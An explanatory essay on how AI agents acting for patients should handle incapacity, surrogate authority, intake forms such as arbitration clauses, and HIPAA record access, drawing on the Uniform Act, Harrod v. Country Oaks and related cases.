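On Monday night, Ruth develops a fever and becomes confused. A neighbor calls an ambulance. Her AI agent has three tasks waiting for Tuesday morning:

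- It will order a refill of her diuretic, a pill that removes excess fluid.
- It will confirm a cardiology visit for the following week, which the clinic will otherwise give to someone else.
- It will ask to transfer her care to a new cardiologist, an idea she approved on Sunday.

At nine on Tuesday, a hospital physician examines Ruth, finds that she cannot understand her treatment choices, and records that she has delirium, which should last several days. Daniel's power as her proxy then begins. That evening Ruth tells the physician in charge of her care that she can make up her own mind. This counts as an objection even if she is confused, so Daniel's power stops, except for decisions needed at once to avoid imminent death or serious harm. On Wednesday a second physician confirms the finding, and his power resumes. By Saturday the infection has subsided, Ruth is lucid, and the finding no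 longer applies.

No one has told the deployer, the company whose software is managing Ruth's appointments, about any of this. The Uniform Act requires clinicians to inform Ruth and Daniel, but not the deployer.

One possible rule is that the AI agent must stop as soon as it has a credible sign that Ruth has lost capacity. This resembles the old common-law rule and is easy to build and check. It would prevent the change of cardiologist, which is good because Ruth can't reconsider it. But she would also lose next week's visit just when she most needs it. A patient who relied on the agent for a dozen small tasks could come home to find that all of them had failed without notice.

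Another rule would limit the AI agent to routine tasks. The agent would confirm the visit, since Ruth arranged it while she had capacity and anyone can cancel it later. It would hold the request for a new cardiologist. The refill is a harder case, even though it seems the most routine of the three tasks. The hospital has paused the diuretic because the infection has left Ruth dehydrated. If the pharmacy delivers a new supply with the old instructions, she may start taking it again when she gets home.

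So the AI agent should treat a task as routine only if Ruth approved it while she had capacity, someone can undo it, and her illness has not changed the reasons for it. Having done the task before is not enough. The refill fails the last condition and should wait for a clinician. Under this test the AI agent will sometimes hold a harmless refill, but a nurse can clear that up in a minute.

The remaining option is to hand control to Daniel. He knows his mother, and his power as her proxy already covers the choice of a doctor. He could keep the visit, ask the hospital about the diuretic and leave the new cardiologist for Ruth to think about. But a handover at midnight on Monday would give him power nine hours before any physician had examined her. The deployer would also have to suspend his control when she objected on Tuesday, restore it on Wednesday and end it on Saturday. A company that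 transfers control easily but returns it slowly would leave Ruth with less control than the law allows her.

The rules work best in sequence. A credible sign of incapacity should limit the AI agent to tasks that pass the three-part test. A formal finding of incapacity should then let Daniel direct the agent, but only for the decisions the finding covers. An objection should restore the earlier limits until a second professional or a court confirms the finding. If Ruth recovers, she should regain control of the agent and receive a list of what it did and what it held back.

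A freeze suits delirium better than dementia. Four days of it protects Ruth's choices, but a year would amount to abandonment, because the AI agent would still be making bookings based on her old preferences. The freeze therefore needs an end date, after which a surrogate takes over or the agent stops. At that point, patients who have no one like Daniel would need a default surrogate or guardian, as they would without an AI agent.

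Ruth could settle some of this in advance. A health-care instruction under the Uniform Act may cover how clinicians and surrogates make and communicate decisions and whom they consult. She could write that her AI agent should keep confirming visits while she is ill and show Daniel everything else. Under the *Restatement*, a written document can also keep an agent's authority in force while the principal is incapacitated. Such a document could cover clerical work by the deployer, but it could not make the deployer her health-care proxy. Deployers should ask patients about this at sign-up, in plain words, because few will think of it themselves.

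### Whether an AI agent should watch for decline

Ruth lives alone and uses her AI agent several times a week, so the agent might have evidence of a decline before any person does. She might ask it the same question six times in an hour, or write messages that no longer make sense, and it would be hard to defend ignoring such signs.

But an AI agent cannot make the legal finding, because the Uniform Act reserves that for licensed human professionals and courts. Recent evidence gives little reason to change this. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models on summaries of 234 cases that Turkish courts had referred to a hospital. For each case, the models had to choose among four legal grounds for protection or recommend no guardianship. The study compared their answers with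 those of a board of specialists in psychiatry, neurology and forensic medicine.

The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the board in 86.3 percent of cases, but a program that always chose the board's most common category would have matched it in 65.8 percent. Accuracy was only 29.6 percent for guardianship on grounds such as old age or serious illness. This is partly because that type of guardianship depends on the person's own request, and the summaries did not record whether anyone had made one.

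Newer models might do better on the same test. The larger limitation is that specialists had already examined every patient and recorded their findings. The models had to interpret signs such as impaired orientation and poor insight, but they did not have to detect them in something like a text message about a refill. They also sorted people into broad categories of guardianship, whereas health-care law treats capacity as specific to each decision. Aydogan and colleagues conclude that AI should only support experts in this work, under their supervision.

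False alarms would be common even with a good detector, because few users lose capacity in any given week. Suppose a deployer monitors 1,000 older patients, five of whom have lost capacity, with a detector that catches 90 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag four or five patients and wrongly flag about 50. If every alarm locked an account, roughly eleven patients would needlessly lose control for each one protected.

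Some apparent warning signs of incapacity are just choices that other people dislike. Ruth, for example, may decide to stop a drug because it makes her dizzy. English law protects unwise choices and forbids inferring incapacity merely from age or appearance. A detector trained to flag unusual decisions by old people would come close to breaking both rules.

An alarm should therefore have small consequences. The AI agent could ask Ruth to confirm, delay any irreversible action for a few hours and offer to call her clinic or someone she has chosen. If she told it at three in the morning to cancel every appointment, it could ask again after breakfast. She should be able to turn this monitoring off, since a running record of how well her mind is working is among the most sensitive kinds of personal data. Stronger evidence, such as a hospital's finding or a call from Daniel that the hospital confirms,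 justifies the longer freeze. A deployer should have to act on that evidence even if Ruth has declined the monitoring.

### Support that may make a surrogate unnecessary

The same software might help Ruth keep making her own decisions. Supported decision-making means helping a person make or communicate a decision that remains theirs. The Uniform Act defines it as assistance from "persons" the patient has chosen, a term that includes companies but not software. An AI agent falls under the Act's separate reference to "technological assistance."

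That phrase applies only to communicating a decision, but it does not matter how a patient comes to understand one. If an AI agent explains a treatment until Ruth understands it, she has capacity to decide about it, and Daniel has no power over that decision.

English law is more explicit. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help them decide. An explanation may use simple language, visual aids "or any other means." A patient who can retain the information only briefly may still be able to decide. As good explanatory software becomes cheap, hospitals will find it harder to argue that trying it was impracticable.

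On Tuesday, at the height of Ruth's delirium, no explanation would have enabled her to decide for herself. By Friday she is clearer but tires quickly, and she loses track when the doctor spends five minutes explaining whether to restart the diuretic at a lower dose. Her AI agent could split the explanation into short steps, show how each choice would affect her breathing and dizziness, and repeat it after she has slept. If she can then tell the doctor what she wants and why, nobody needs to decide for her.

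In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the medical ethicists Florian Funer and Christin Hempeler argue for more investment in tools of this kind. They describe websites adapted for people with dementia, visual aids, and language models that can change the difficulty of a text in seconds. Other tools help people record their wishes before they lose capacity. The DiAD app, for example, simulates future states of health so that users can reflect on which they would accept.

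The evidence for such tools is mixed. Funer and Hempeler cite a review in which web-based planning programs improved users' knowledge and increased the number who documented their wishes. They also cite a review that found American planning apps limited in quality and scope. Neither result shows that software can restore a patient's capacity to make a decision at the bedside, and separate trials would be needed to test that.

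Funer and Hempeler also warn that AI tools may nudge users toward particular treatments or ways of expressing their values, oversimplify hard trade-offs, and invent facts. Sim and colleagues' workshops show that it can be hard to separate help from influence. One participant said that the prototype gave her words for what she was feeling. Another felt that it was training her, and said she adjusted her stated preferences as she went along. A third complained that it was too agreeable and never challenged him. All three were well enough to notice what the software was doing, which a patient recovering from delirium might not be.

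Some critics object to any system that ends support when a person falls below a threshold of capacity. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* reports an argument by the scholars Harding and Taşcıoğlu that England's decision-by-decision test makes it easier for others to take over complex matters. Their concern is fair in Ruth's case. The AI agent should not stop helping her because a physician has signed a form. Even on Tuesday, when Daniel was deciding, it could have helped her tell him that she was frightened or in pain.

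*Mind, machine, and the law*, an article on neurotechnology and disability rights, adds that people must be free to decide whether to use an assistive technology. If Ruth would rather hear about the diuretic from a nurse, the hospital should not treat that as evidence that she lacks capacity.

Clinicians can guard against steering without much new law. Before accepting Ruth's decision, the doctor should ask her to explain it in her own words with the screen turned off, and should mention at least one option the software left out. The doctor should also find out who runs the software. A hospital's AI agent might explain an early discharge clearly but steer her toward it because the hospital needs the bed.

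## What a grant of authority covers

Even after a proxy's power takes effect, it covers only some of the documents involved in a patient's care. In a 2024 California case, a nephew signed two contracts when his uncle entered a nursing home, but he had the power to sign only the first.

### Harrod v. Country Oaks Partners

Charles Logan named his nephew, Mark Harrod, as his proxy on a form from the California Medical Association. The form let Harrod consent to or refuse medical care, choose or reject doctors and facilities, and receive and release medical records. About two years later, Logan broke his femur in a fall and could no longer walk, so he entered Country Oaks Care Center, a skilled nursing facility, for rehabilitation and help with daily living.

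Harrod signed an admission agreement that set out the services, the payment terms and the facility's rules. California requires facilities to use the state's wording for that agreement without changes. He also signed a separate arbitration agreement, under which a private arbitrator, rather than a judge or jury, would decide any dispute over Logan's care. The arbitration agreement had a boxed warning at the top that the facility would admit and treat Logan even if Harrod did not sign it.

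Logan stayed about a month. He sued, alleging that negligent care led to a second fall and fracture and to pressure ulcers, and that staff put him in diapers unnecessarily. The facility's owners asked the court to send the case to arbitration because Harrod had agreed to it.

In *Reply Brief on the Merits*, Chamberlain, Dato and colleagues (2023) argued on behalf of the nursing home's owners that the power to choose a nursing home includes the power to handle the paperwork that comes with it. They wrote that nearly every nursing home asks for an arbitration agreement. California's health-care statute does not mention arbitration, so they relied on ordinary agency law, which lets an agent do whatever is "necessary or proper and usual" for the task. In *Madden v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1976), the California Supreme Court had allowed a state board to agree to arbitration for public employees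 when it negotiated their group health plan. The lawyers saw no reason to trust a board more than a close relative.

Logan could have trusted his nephew Harrod completely and still have authorized him to make only health care decisions. A man who may refuse a ventilator for his uncle can presumably be trusted with an arbitration form, but that trust doesn't give him the authority to sign it.

In *Harrod v. Country Oaks Partners, LLC* (2024), Justice Jenkins, writing for a unanimous seven-member court, rejected the owners' argument. The statute's examples of health-care decisions include choosing a hospital, approving surgery and withholding artificial nutrition. All concern who provides care or what may happen to the patient's body, so an agreement about lawsuits does not belong among them.

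California also has a standard form for financial powers of attorney. A person can initial one line to give someone power over claims and litigation, including arbitration, and another to give them power to pay for medical care. A patient might give those powers to her daughter and leave health-care decisions to her nephew. She would not expect the nephew to be able to overrule her daughter about a lawsuit.

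Jenkins also noted that the statute gives the same power over health-care decisions to surrogates patients name in haste and even to some the facility selects. If arbitration were a health-care decision, a nursing home could pick the relative who then waived the patient's right to sue the home. This danger may be the most persuasive reason for the result, though the opinion states it less bluntly.

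In *Madden*, the board had the power to negotiate contracts that included a grievance procedure, so deciding how to resolve disputes was part of its job. Harrod's job was to obtain nursing care, and he could do all of it without signing the second agreement. The test is whether someone can do the whole task without the extra power. If so, using that power isn't a necessary step, even if it is presented together with steps that are necessary.

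The court in *Harrod* did not decide what happens when a facility makes arbitration a condition of care. It also left patients free to authorize arbitration by signing a broader power of attorney, which kept the ruling from conflicting with federal law. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts. In 2017 the US Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a Kentucky rule that a proxy could waive a jury trial only if the power of attorney expressly allowed it. Under *Harrod*, general wording authorizes arbitration if it is broad enough, but "health care decisions" was too narrow.

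### How other states have ruled

Two months after *Harrod*, the Arkansas Court of Appeals (2024) observed that most state courts that have faced the issue agree with California. Werne (2026), in *Optional Arbitration Not a “Health-Care Decision,” Mississippi Supreme Court Rules*, reports that Mississippi's highest court reached the same result in February 2026 by only four votes to three. In that case, Verna Hawkins had signed all of her husband's admission papers, and the nursing home claimed that she did so as his default surrogate.

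The dissent in *Manhattan Nursing and Rehabilitation Center, LLC v. Hawkins* (FindLaw) objected that the rule makes arbitration almost impossible. Federal regulations forbid nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid, about 96 percent of those in Mississippi, from making arbitration a condition of admission. The agreement therefore has to be optional, and under the rule a default surrogate cannot sign an optional one. The rule is a real disadvantage to nursing homes, but no patient goes without care because of it.

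The dissent made a better point about the other optional forms that relatives sign, such as those that assign Medicare benefits to the facility or open a trust account for the resident. Those forms stay in force. If a surrogate lacks authority to sign an arbitration agreement because it is optional, it is unclear why the other forms are valid. The reason is probably that they help pay for the care and the resident gives up little by them. If so, courts should consider what the patient gives up as well as whether the form was optional.

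Colorado has a stricter rule than California. Berger (2026) held in *Reno v. Continuum at Sharmar, Inc* that a medical power of attorney covers arbitration only if it expressly grants that power. This wording resembles the Kentucky rule that the US Supreme Court struck down, but Berger's reasoning rests largely on what counts as medical treatment under Colorado's statute.

ElderLawAnswers' *Signing Arbitration Agreement Not a Healthcare Decision* describes a later case in Kentucky's highest court, in which a private-pay facility required Sandra Norris to sign an arbitration agreement before it would admit her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. In August 2025 the court held that she had no power to sign it, because the state's statute lets a spouse decide only about medical procedures, treatments and interventions. The judges distinguished earlier cases about guardians and proxies with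 general power over health care, who may sign such an agreement when admission requires it. Whether a signature binds the patient can therefore depend on where the signer's power came from.

In 2024 the Tennessee Supreme Court considered the opposite situation from the one in *Harrod*. Granville Williams had given Karen Sams power over "all claims and litigation matters" but not over health care. The court held that the optional arbitration agreement she signed at his assisted-living facility was not a health-care decision, and enforced it. Day on Torts' *Nursing Home Arbitration Agreement Ruled a Healthcare Decision* reports a different result for another Tennessee nursing home, whose optional agreement stated that signing it was a health-care decision. The Court of Appeals accepted that description, so the resident's daughter, who had no power over health care, lacked authority to sign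 the agreement.

### What a clinic may believe

These rulings concern actual authority, the power the patient gave. Nursing homes also rely on apparent authority, the power outsiders may reasonably believe a patient gave because of what the patient said or did.

In the Colorado case, Marjorie Henderson attended the first half of her admission meeting, then left for another appointment. Her daughter finished the paperwork alone. Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *Colorado Court of Appeals Limits Use of Medical Powers of Attorney* explains that the court found no apparent authority because leaving the meeting did not show that Henderson agreed to arbitration.

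Alabama's Supreme Court was less forgiving in October 2025, when it sent Jeanne Sliman's claim to arbitration. She had signed an optional arbitration agreement for her husband Ernest, who was 84 and had a history of dementia, and nobody produced a power of attorney. According to FindLaw's *Mobile Nursing and Rehabilitation Center, LLC v. Sliman*, a resident in Alabama can give a relative apparent authority only while he has capacity, so Jeanne had to prove that Ernest lacked it when she signed. She said he had phoned their son twice in five minutes to ask when the football started, but ElderLawAnswers' *Arbitration Agreement Enforceable When Incapacity Not Proven* reports that the court held she had not proved his incapacity at the time of signing.

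Ruth is more exposed to this kind of argument than Ernest was, because nobody doubts her capacity. If her AI agent completes a clinic's forms for a year and she never complains, the clinic may say that she led it to believe the agent could sign anything. A limit in her account settings would not help much if the clinic never saw it. The clinic needs to receive the limit with the booking, in a form it can check.

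### Three levels of power

The Uniform Act in effect divides a surrogate's powers into three levels. A surrogate has some powers by default, has others only if the patient expressly grants them, and may not use the rest unless a court authorizes it or a narrow exception applies.

A proxy's authority covers ordinary health-care decisions, from choosing a doctor to refusing a ventilator. Ruth left the treatment lines on her form blank, but this does not reduce Daniel's power. The Uniform Law Commission's model form includes a warning that a proxy may make every decision state law permits unless the patient adds a limit. Section 18 also lets a proxy or default surrogate apply for insurance and public benefits if nobody else has that authority. Daniel could apply for Medicaid on Ruth's behalf, but this power would not let him spend down her savings to make her eligible.

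A proxy can admit a patient to a mental health facility as a voluntary patient only if the grant expressly allows it. Even then, the stay may not exceed the number of days the patient specified or the state's limit for guardians, whichever is shorter.

A proxy also needs express authority to agree to some long nursing-home stays, but the Act's text and its official comment differ on which ones. Under the text, a proxy without that authority may not agree to a stay of more than 100 days if any one of these is true: the patient objects, a reasonable alternative exists, or the patient is not terminally ill. Under the comment, the limit applies only when the patient objects. Ruth has heart failure but is not dying. If she were content to go to a nursing home for six months, Daniel could place her there under the comment but not under the text. Legislatures that adopt the Act should specify which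 rule they intend.

At the third level, section 19 bars default surrogates from making any decision that a guardian could not make, or could make only with a court's specific permission. The drafters give sterilization as an example. Without this rule, a relative could avoid the court by never applying to become guardian.

The same section protects people with long-term disabilities who routinely use a ventilator or artificial nutrition or hydration and have not objected to it. Suppose a man with muscular dystrophy has used a ventilator for ten years and is now in the hospital with pneumonia. His proxy may not have it withdrawn just because a stranger in his position might not want it. The proxy may do so only if the man expressly instructed it, if he no longer needs the ventilator, or if he has had a major decline from which doctors do not expect him to recover and there is no sign that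 he wants the ventilator.

England puts life support at the second level. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a proxy may consent to or refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the lasting power of attorney expressly provides for it. Under the Uniform Act, Daniel can refuse a ventilator for Ruth even if the document grants him authority only in general terms, but in Leeds he could not.

The levels depend on more than how dangerous a decision is. Without special wording, an American proxy can refuse a ventilator but cannot agree to a week in a psychiatric ward. One explanation is that people who sign a health-care power of attorney usually have life support in mind, and few imagine that they are letting someone confine them. *Harrod* rests on a similar idea about what authority the patient meant to give. This suggests that an AI agent's authority should start from what a person would expect to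 have granted by tapping through a sign-up page for software that books visits.

### The levels applied to an AI agent

The table is a proposal for a patient who has capacity; no statute assigns an AI agent's tasks to these levels. Ruth gives "general permission" when she signs up. She gives "express permission" by naming the task, either each time or in a standing instruction she can read back later. The remaining tasks stay with Ruth or, if she loses capacity, with her surrogate.

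| Task | Proposed level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a visit with a clinician Ruth already sees | General permission | She will see the booking and can cancel it. |
| Cancelling a visit | Express permission | She may wait months for another. |
| Intake forms | General permission for facts such as her address; each signature needs its own answer | She can correct a fact, but a signature may promise money or give up a right. |
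| Refills | Express permission, which can cover a named medicine for a set period | The old instructions may be wrong after an illness or a change of dose. |
| Benefit applications | Express permission, with Ruth reviewing the finished form | She has to answer for statements about her income and savings. |
| Choice of clinician | Express permission; Ruth names the clinician or sets the criteria | The Uniform Act treats this as a health-care decision. |
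| Consent to a procedure | Ruth or her surrogate only | Someone has to understand the risks and accept them. |
| Refusal of treatment | Ruth or her surrogate only | A mistaken refusal may be irreversible. |

Some of these placements are open to dispute. The level should depend on what the action does to Ruth, so cancelling an appointment may belong at a different level from booking one, even though a deployer would probably treat them as one feature because both change a calendar. A patient who loses her only appointment before winter has lost some care, and cancelling an operation may amount to refusing it.

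Choosing a clinician could require more involvement from the patient. Ruth might reasonably tell her AI agent to find any dermatologist who takes her insurance and is free this week. But she would want to choose the cardiologist who will treat her for the next ten years herself, because standing criteria are a poor substitute for that choice. A deployer could distinguish the two cases by asking whether she expects to see the clinician once or regularly.

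The two treatment rows still let Ruth tell her doctor to follow the software's advice, just as she could with Daniel's, provided she understands what she is agreeing to and tells the doctor herself. The rows may seem paternalistic, but they only prevent the AI agent from giving the answer in her place. The agent may still deliver a refusal that she has actually expressed. Even if the software could predict her choices very accurately, that would not mean she had authorized it to make them, whatever weight the predictions deserve in treatment decisions.

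Ruth should be able to narrow any of these permissions. She should also be able to widen the first two levels, just as a patient can add express words to a power of attorney. The deployer would have to build the limits, and clinics would have to stop accepting a box ticked by an AI agent as a patient's consent.

### Ruth's intake packet

Once she recovers from her infection, Ruth decides to see the new cardiologist after all. The clinic's AI agent offers her AI agent an appointment time and sends a packet with five items and one button marked "Accept all."

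Ruth's AI agent should not press it. The admission papers in *Harrod* included a page stating that Logan could sign for himself but wanted his nephew to sign six kinds of document. All six boxes were ticked, but the name on the patient's signature line was that of the nephew, Mark Harrod. The court did not need to decide how much weight the page deserved, but a page on which the nephew authorizes himself is weak evidence of what his uncle wanted. For the same reason, Ruth's AI agent should never fill in her name as though she had signed, and the clinic's records should show which items the software completed.

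Ruth named this cardiologist and asked for a morning appointment, so the AI agent may accept Tuesday at 9:30. It may also give the clinic her name, date of birth and insurance number without asking her to approve each detail, because booking requires them.

The consent-to-treat form covers an examination and routine tests. The AI agent should leave it blank and show it to Ruth, perhaps with a note that it also allows students to be present. The clinic loses nothing by waiting, because she can sign when she arrives and ask about anything she dislikes. If the AI agent accepted on her behalf, the completed form would give the clinic no better reason to think she understood it.

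The payment promise makes Ruth responsible for all charges that her insurer does not cover. In *Harrod*, both sides assumed that Harrod could sign the admission agreement, which contained payment terms, even though California lists paying for medical care among the financial powers. When a patient cannot sign, it makes sense to let the person arranging care accept its ordinary price. But Ruth can sign for herself, so her AI agent should pass an open-ended promise like this one to her. The agent may pay a fixed charge within a limit she has set, such as a $40 copayment.

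The data-sharing consent contains two requests. The first would let Ruth's former cardiologist send records to the new clinic. If she has asked for that transfer, the AI agent may approve it for those records and that recipient. The second would let the clinic share her information with unnamed "partners." She does not need that to see a cardiologist, so it is outside the task under the *Harrod* test, and the AI agent should leave the box unticked unless she decides otherwise.

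The AI agent should also leave the arbitration clause unsigned. If signing is optional, the agent can leave the clause blank, tell Ruth and book the visit anyway. She can agree later, but getting out of a signed agreement may take a lawsuit. In Colorado, though, patients may cancel a health-care arbitration agreement for any reason within three months.

A mandatory clause is a harder case. The federal ban on compulsory arbitration covers only long-term care facilities, so in some states a cardiology clinic may be able to require arbitration. Courts that let a proxy accept a mandatory clause do so partly because an incapacitated patient could otherwise go without care. That reason does not apply to Ruth, who can read the clause and decide whether seeing this cardiologist is worth agreeing to it, so the AI agent should stop and ask her.

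If the AI agent accepted the clause anyway, Ruth might have less protection than Logan did. A court that treated the AI agent as her tool could count its click as hers, and she could not then argue that someone else had exceeded their authority. She could make that argument if the court treated the deployer as her legal agent. Until courts settle the matter, she is safer if the software cannot accept the clause.

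Legislatures could require this, but a statute that barred AI agents only from accepting arbitration clauses would be open to the same challenge that defeated Kentucky's rule. A statute would be more likely to survive if it required the patient's own approval for any waiver of legal rights and any open-ended promise to pay, and enforced both requirements in the same way.

### Confirmation before action

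Under section 21 of the Uniform Act, the clinician in charge must, if possible, tell the patient what a surrogate has decided, and who the surrogate is, before carrying out the decision. This applies even when the patient has been found to lack capacity. It would be odd to give Ruth, who is able to object, less notice of what software is doing.

Even under a narrow grant, Ruth's AI agent could do most of the tedious work in the intake packet, although critics of such grants argue that an agent that keeps stopping to ask is hardly worth having. It could book the visit, fill in her history and medicines, arrange the transfer of records and leave two optional items unsigned. Ruth would have to deal with the consent form and the payment promise, but she would have faced both at the front desk anyway.

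Requiring the AI agent to ask first is harder on some patients. A person exhausted by chemotherapy may want to hand over everything, and a good appointment may disappear while the AI agent waits for an answer. Standing instructions can reduce both problems. Ruth could authorize any morning visit with her own doctors, or let the AI agent hold a scarce appointment while it asks her. She could not remove every limit with one tap at sign-up, because such a broad permission would show very little about what she expected.

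If Ruth's AI agent takes sixty small steps a month, the proposed levels might require it to ask her about only five or six. With fewer requests, she would also be more likely to read each one.

Nursing homes provide some evidence that people do refuse agreements when the choice is presented separately. In one arbitration case, 85 percent of a facility's residents had refused to sign the optional agreement, according to ElderLawAnswers' *Health Care Agent Cannot Bind Patient to Optional Arbitration*. That is only one facility, and a paper form at admission differs from a message on a phone. A separate form is also not always enough. Harrod signed his despite the boxed warning, and Jeanne Sliman alleged that nobody had told her hers was optional.

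The wording and timing of a request therefore matter as much as the number of requests. Ruth learns almost nothing from "Approve intake packet?" The AI agent would do better to explain that the clinic wants her to pay whatever her insurer refuses to cover, and that she can raise this with the clinic before the visit. Declining should be as easy as approving. If she does not reply, the agent should leave the item undone and make sure she knows it is undone, because a 74-year-old with heart failure who doesn't answer may be asleep or back in the hospital.

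Deployers should not treat each tap as proof that Ruth accepted the risk. A high approval rate does not show whether she was paying attention, since most requests from a good AI agent should be approved. It is more informative to measure how often patients catch the requests that are wrong. A deployer could test this with volunteers by including an occasional mistake, such as a refill at twice the usual dose, and seeing who notices. If few people do, the deployer should redesign the request or have a pharmacist or nurse check that kind of task. It should not be able to blame Ruth for missing an error that most of its testers missed.

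## Access to records and proof of authority

The limits Ruth sets on her AI agent protect her only if clinics can see them, and at present they can't. She gave the agent her portal password, so the clinic's computers record its actions as hers. To fix this, the agent would need a lawful way to access her records under its own name, and the clinic would need a way to check that she authorized it.

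### Four ways into a record

The main US law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its privacy rule binds "covered entities", mainly insurers and most providers, and their "business associates", the contractors that handle records for them. Patients and the people who help them usually get access to records in one of four ways.

The patient's own right of access is the most basic way to get records. Ruth can ask any covered entity for her records. The entity has had 30 days to answer, but a new federal rule cuts that to 15 days, with one possible 30-day extension (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, and covered entities then have 180 days to comply, according to the US Government Accountability Office notice *Department of Health and Human Services*. An AI agent can draft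 and send a request for Ruth, but the right remains hers, and the hospital may ask for proof that the request came from her.

A personal representative, meaning someone with legal authority to make a patient's health decisions, can also get access. Under 45 CFR 164.502(g), a covered entity must treat the representative as if they were the patient for records relevant to those decisions. While Daniel was deciding for Ruth in the hospital, he could ask for her cardiology notes on the same terms as she could. A provider may refuse a representative whom it reasonably suspects of abuse or neglect. Under HIPAA, other law, mostly state law, determines who has the authority to decide for a patient. The Uniform Act requires a proxy to be a human being, so an AI agent can't get access as a personal representative either.

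An app that the patient connects is the best fit for a patient-side AI agent. Under the new rule, patients have a right to receive their electronic records through a "personal health application", which Pennic describes as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages. Ruth's deployer is a consumer technology company, so its software probably qualifies. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) explains that the rule separates apps used mainly by or for the patient from products acting for a health-care organization. Amazon serves both hospitals and patients, so its assistant could fall into either category, depending on who runs it and for whom.

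The law treats this as Ruth's own request. If she instead directs a hospital to send a copy to somebody else, she is making a third-party directive, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that a federal court narrowed the scope of such directives in the *Azar* decision. A deployer therefore does better to request the records as Ruth's app than as an outside company to which she wants them sent.

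The last route is a proxy account, a second login to the patient's portal in the helper's own name. Hospitals designed this portal feature for relatives and set their own conditions for its use. Nothing in HIPAA prevents a hospital from creating a similar account for an AI agent, and doing so would at least record the agent's activity under the agent's own name.

### What protects the data afterwards

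HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the record. The privacy rule applies while Ruth's notes are with her clinic, or with an AI agent that a contractor runs for the clinic. If she has a copy sent to an app she chose, the rule no longer applies to that copy.

The Federal Trade Commission can still act against a deployer that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users when someone obtains their data without authorization. In 2023 the commission used that rule against GoodRx, a drug-discount company that had shared users' health information with advertisers, and GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. Some states also have health-privacy laws. Ruth did not finish reading her deployer's terms, but much of her protection depends on what the deployer promised in them.

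Records that Ruth gives to Daniel also lose HIPAA protection. But Daniel has one patient's file and no advertising business, while a deployer may hold millions of files and have several ways to make money from them.

A hospital that expects Ruth's deployer to misuse her data can warn her, but it has to respect her choice. According to *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*, a page on the compliance website HIPAA Guide, federal officials treat a refusal to release records through an app as a violation unless the connection would endanger the hospital's own systems.

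### Reading and deciding as separate grants

The Uniform Act lets Ruth give Daniel access to her records from the day she signs, perhaps years before he has any power to decide. The model form has a separate line she can initial to grant this access. Early access is sensible because a proxy who first opens the file in an emergency is unlikely to understand it.

AI agents need the same separation, though partly for a different reason. The law lets Daniel read records early because reading is the lesser of his powers. When software has both powers, reading may do the more lasting harm, since nobody can recall a record once it has reached the wrong company. An AI agent can also book an appointment using her insurance details and free mornings, without reading twenty years of visit notes.

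An AI agent's permission to read a patient's records should be separate from its permission to act for her. For example, an agent that explains her test results should not automatically be able to request refills. Permission to read could also be granted separately for different records, such as cardiology notes and mental health records.

The connections that hospitals offer to apps mostly let software read records but not change them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), the federal office that sets standards for medical-record software, wants to favor connections that "move beyond read-only interactions", according to its summary of proposals, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Until those are common, an AI agent that needs to cancel a visit or request a refill will often have to phone the clinic or log in with the patient's password, which gives it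 full access to the account.

### What happened when relatives shared passwords

Families faced this problem long before AI agents did. *Security and Privacy Risks Associated With Adult Patient Portal Accounts in US Hospitals* (Latulipe, Mazumder and colleagues, 2020) reports a telephone survey that asked 102 hospitals how a caregiver could use an adult patient's portal. Sixty-eight percent offered proxy accounts, yet 45 percent of the staff who answered endorsed sharing the patient's password. Only 19 percent of the hospitals with proxy accounts let the patient limit what the proxy could see.

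The survey measured what staff told callers, which may differ from written policy, and hospitals may have improved since. It still shows that offering a safer option is not enough to stop password sharing. If a daughter has to fill in a form to get a proxy account, and that account shows her everything anyway, borrowing her mother's password takes less effort and exposes nothing more.

The practice also seems to be common among parents. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* (Ip, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analyzed messages sent from teenagers' accounts at three children's hospitals. In more than half of the accounts that had sent messages, the wording indicated that a parent had been writing, even though the hospitals had set up the accounts partly so that teenagers could discuss private matters with their doctors. Parents arrange much of their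 children's care, so the rate for adult patients could be quite different.

Convenience explains much of this. Kristen Valdes, who runs the health-data company b.well Connected Health, told a conference in November 2026 that she had used more than 40 portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease and sees specialists in several states. Health Data Management reports that many of those portals ran on the same software but still needed separate accounts. A parent in that position will gladly give all 40 passwords to an AI agent.

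An AI agent logged in as the patient creates the same problem as the relatives and makes it worse. Suppose Ruth's agent had sent her clinic a polite, well-organized message on the Tuesday when she was delirious. A nurse reading it under Ruth's name could reasonably have concluded that she was thinking clearly, whereas a message written by Daniel might have sounded like him. The log would record only that Ruth had logged in, so if the message contained a mistake, she would have to prove that she didn't write it.

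### How clinicians check a human surrogate

Hospitals do not investigate surrogates closely. Under HIPAA, a covered entity must verify the identity and authority of anyone who requests a patient's information, unless it already knows both. This can mean looking at a driver's license and a copy of the power of attorney.

The Uniform Act requires even less proof for treatment decisions. A clinician may assume, without inquiry, that an advance directive is genuine, valid and still in effect, unless there is good cause to believe otherwise. If Daniel shows the physician a copy of Ruth's form at two in the morning, the physician can act on it without finding the witnesses. A default surrogate has no form to show, so the clinician may ask that person to sign a declaration, under penalty of perjury, stating the facts that give them authority.

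There are good reasons for this leniency. Checking takes time that a very sick patient may not have, and most people who turn up with a form are who they claim to be. A forger would have to appear in person, in front of staff who may know the family, and could deceive only one hospital about one patient.

Those reasons do not hold for an AI agent. Someone who learns to fake a grant of authority to software can use the method on ten thousand patients in an afternoon, without meeting anyone in person. Checking is also quicker, because a computer can verify a digital signature in well under a second. A rule that lets clinicians trust a paper form without inquiry should therefore not extend to software that merely claims to act for a patient.

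### Authenticated delegation, step by step

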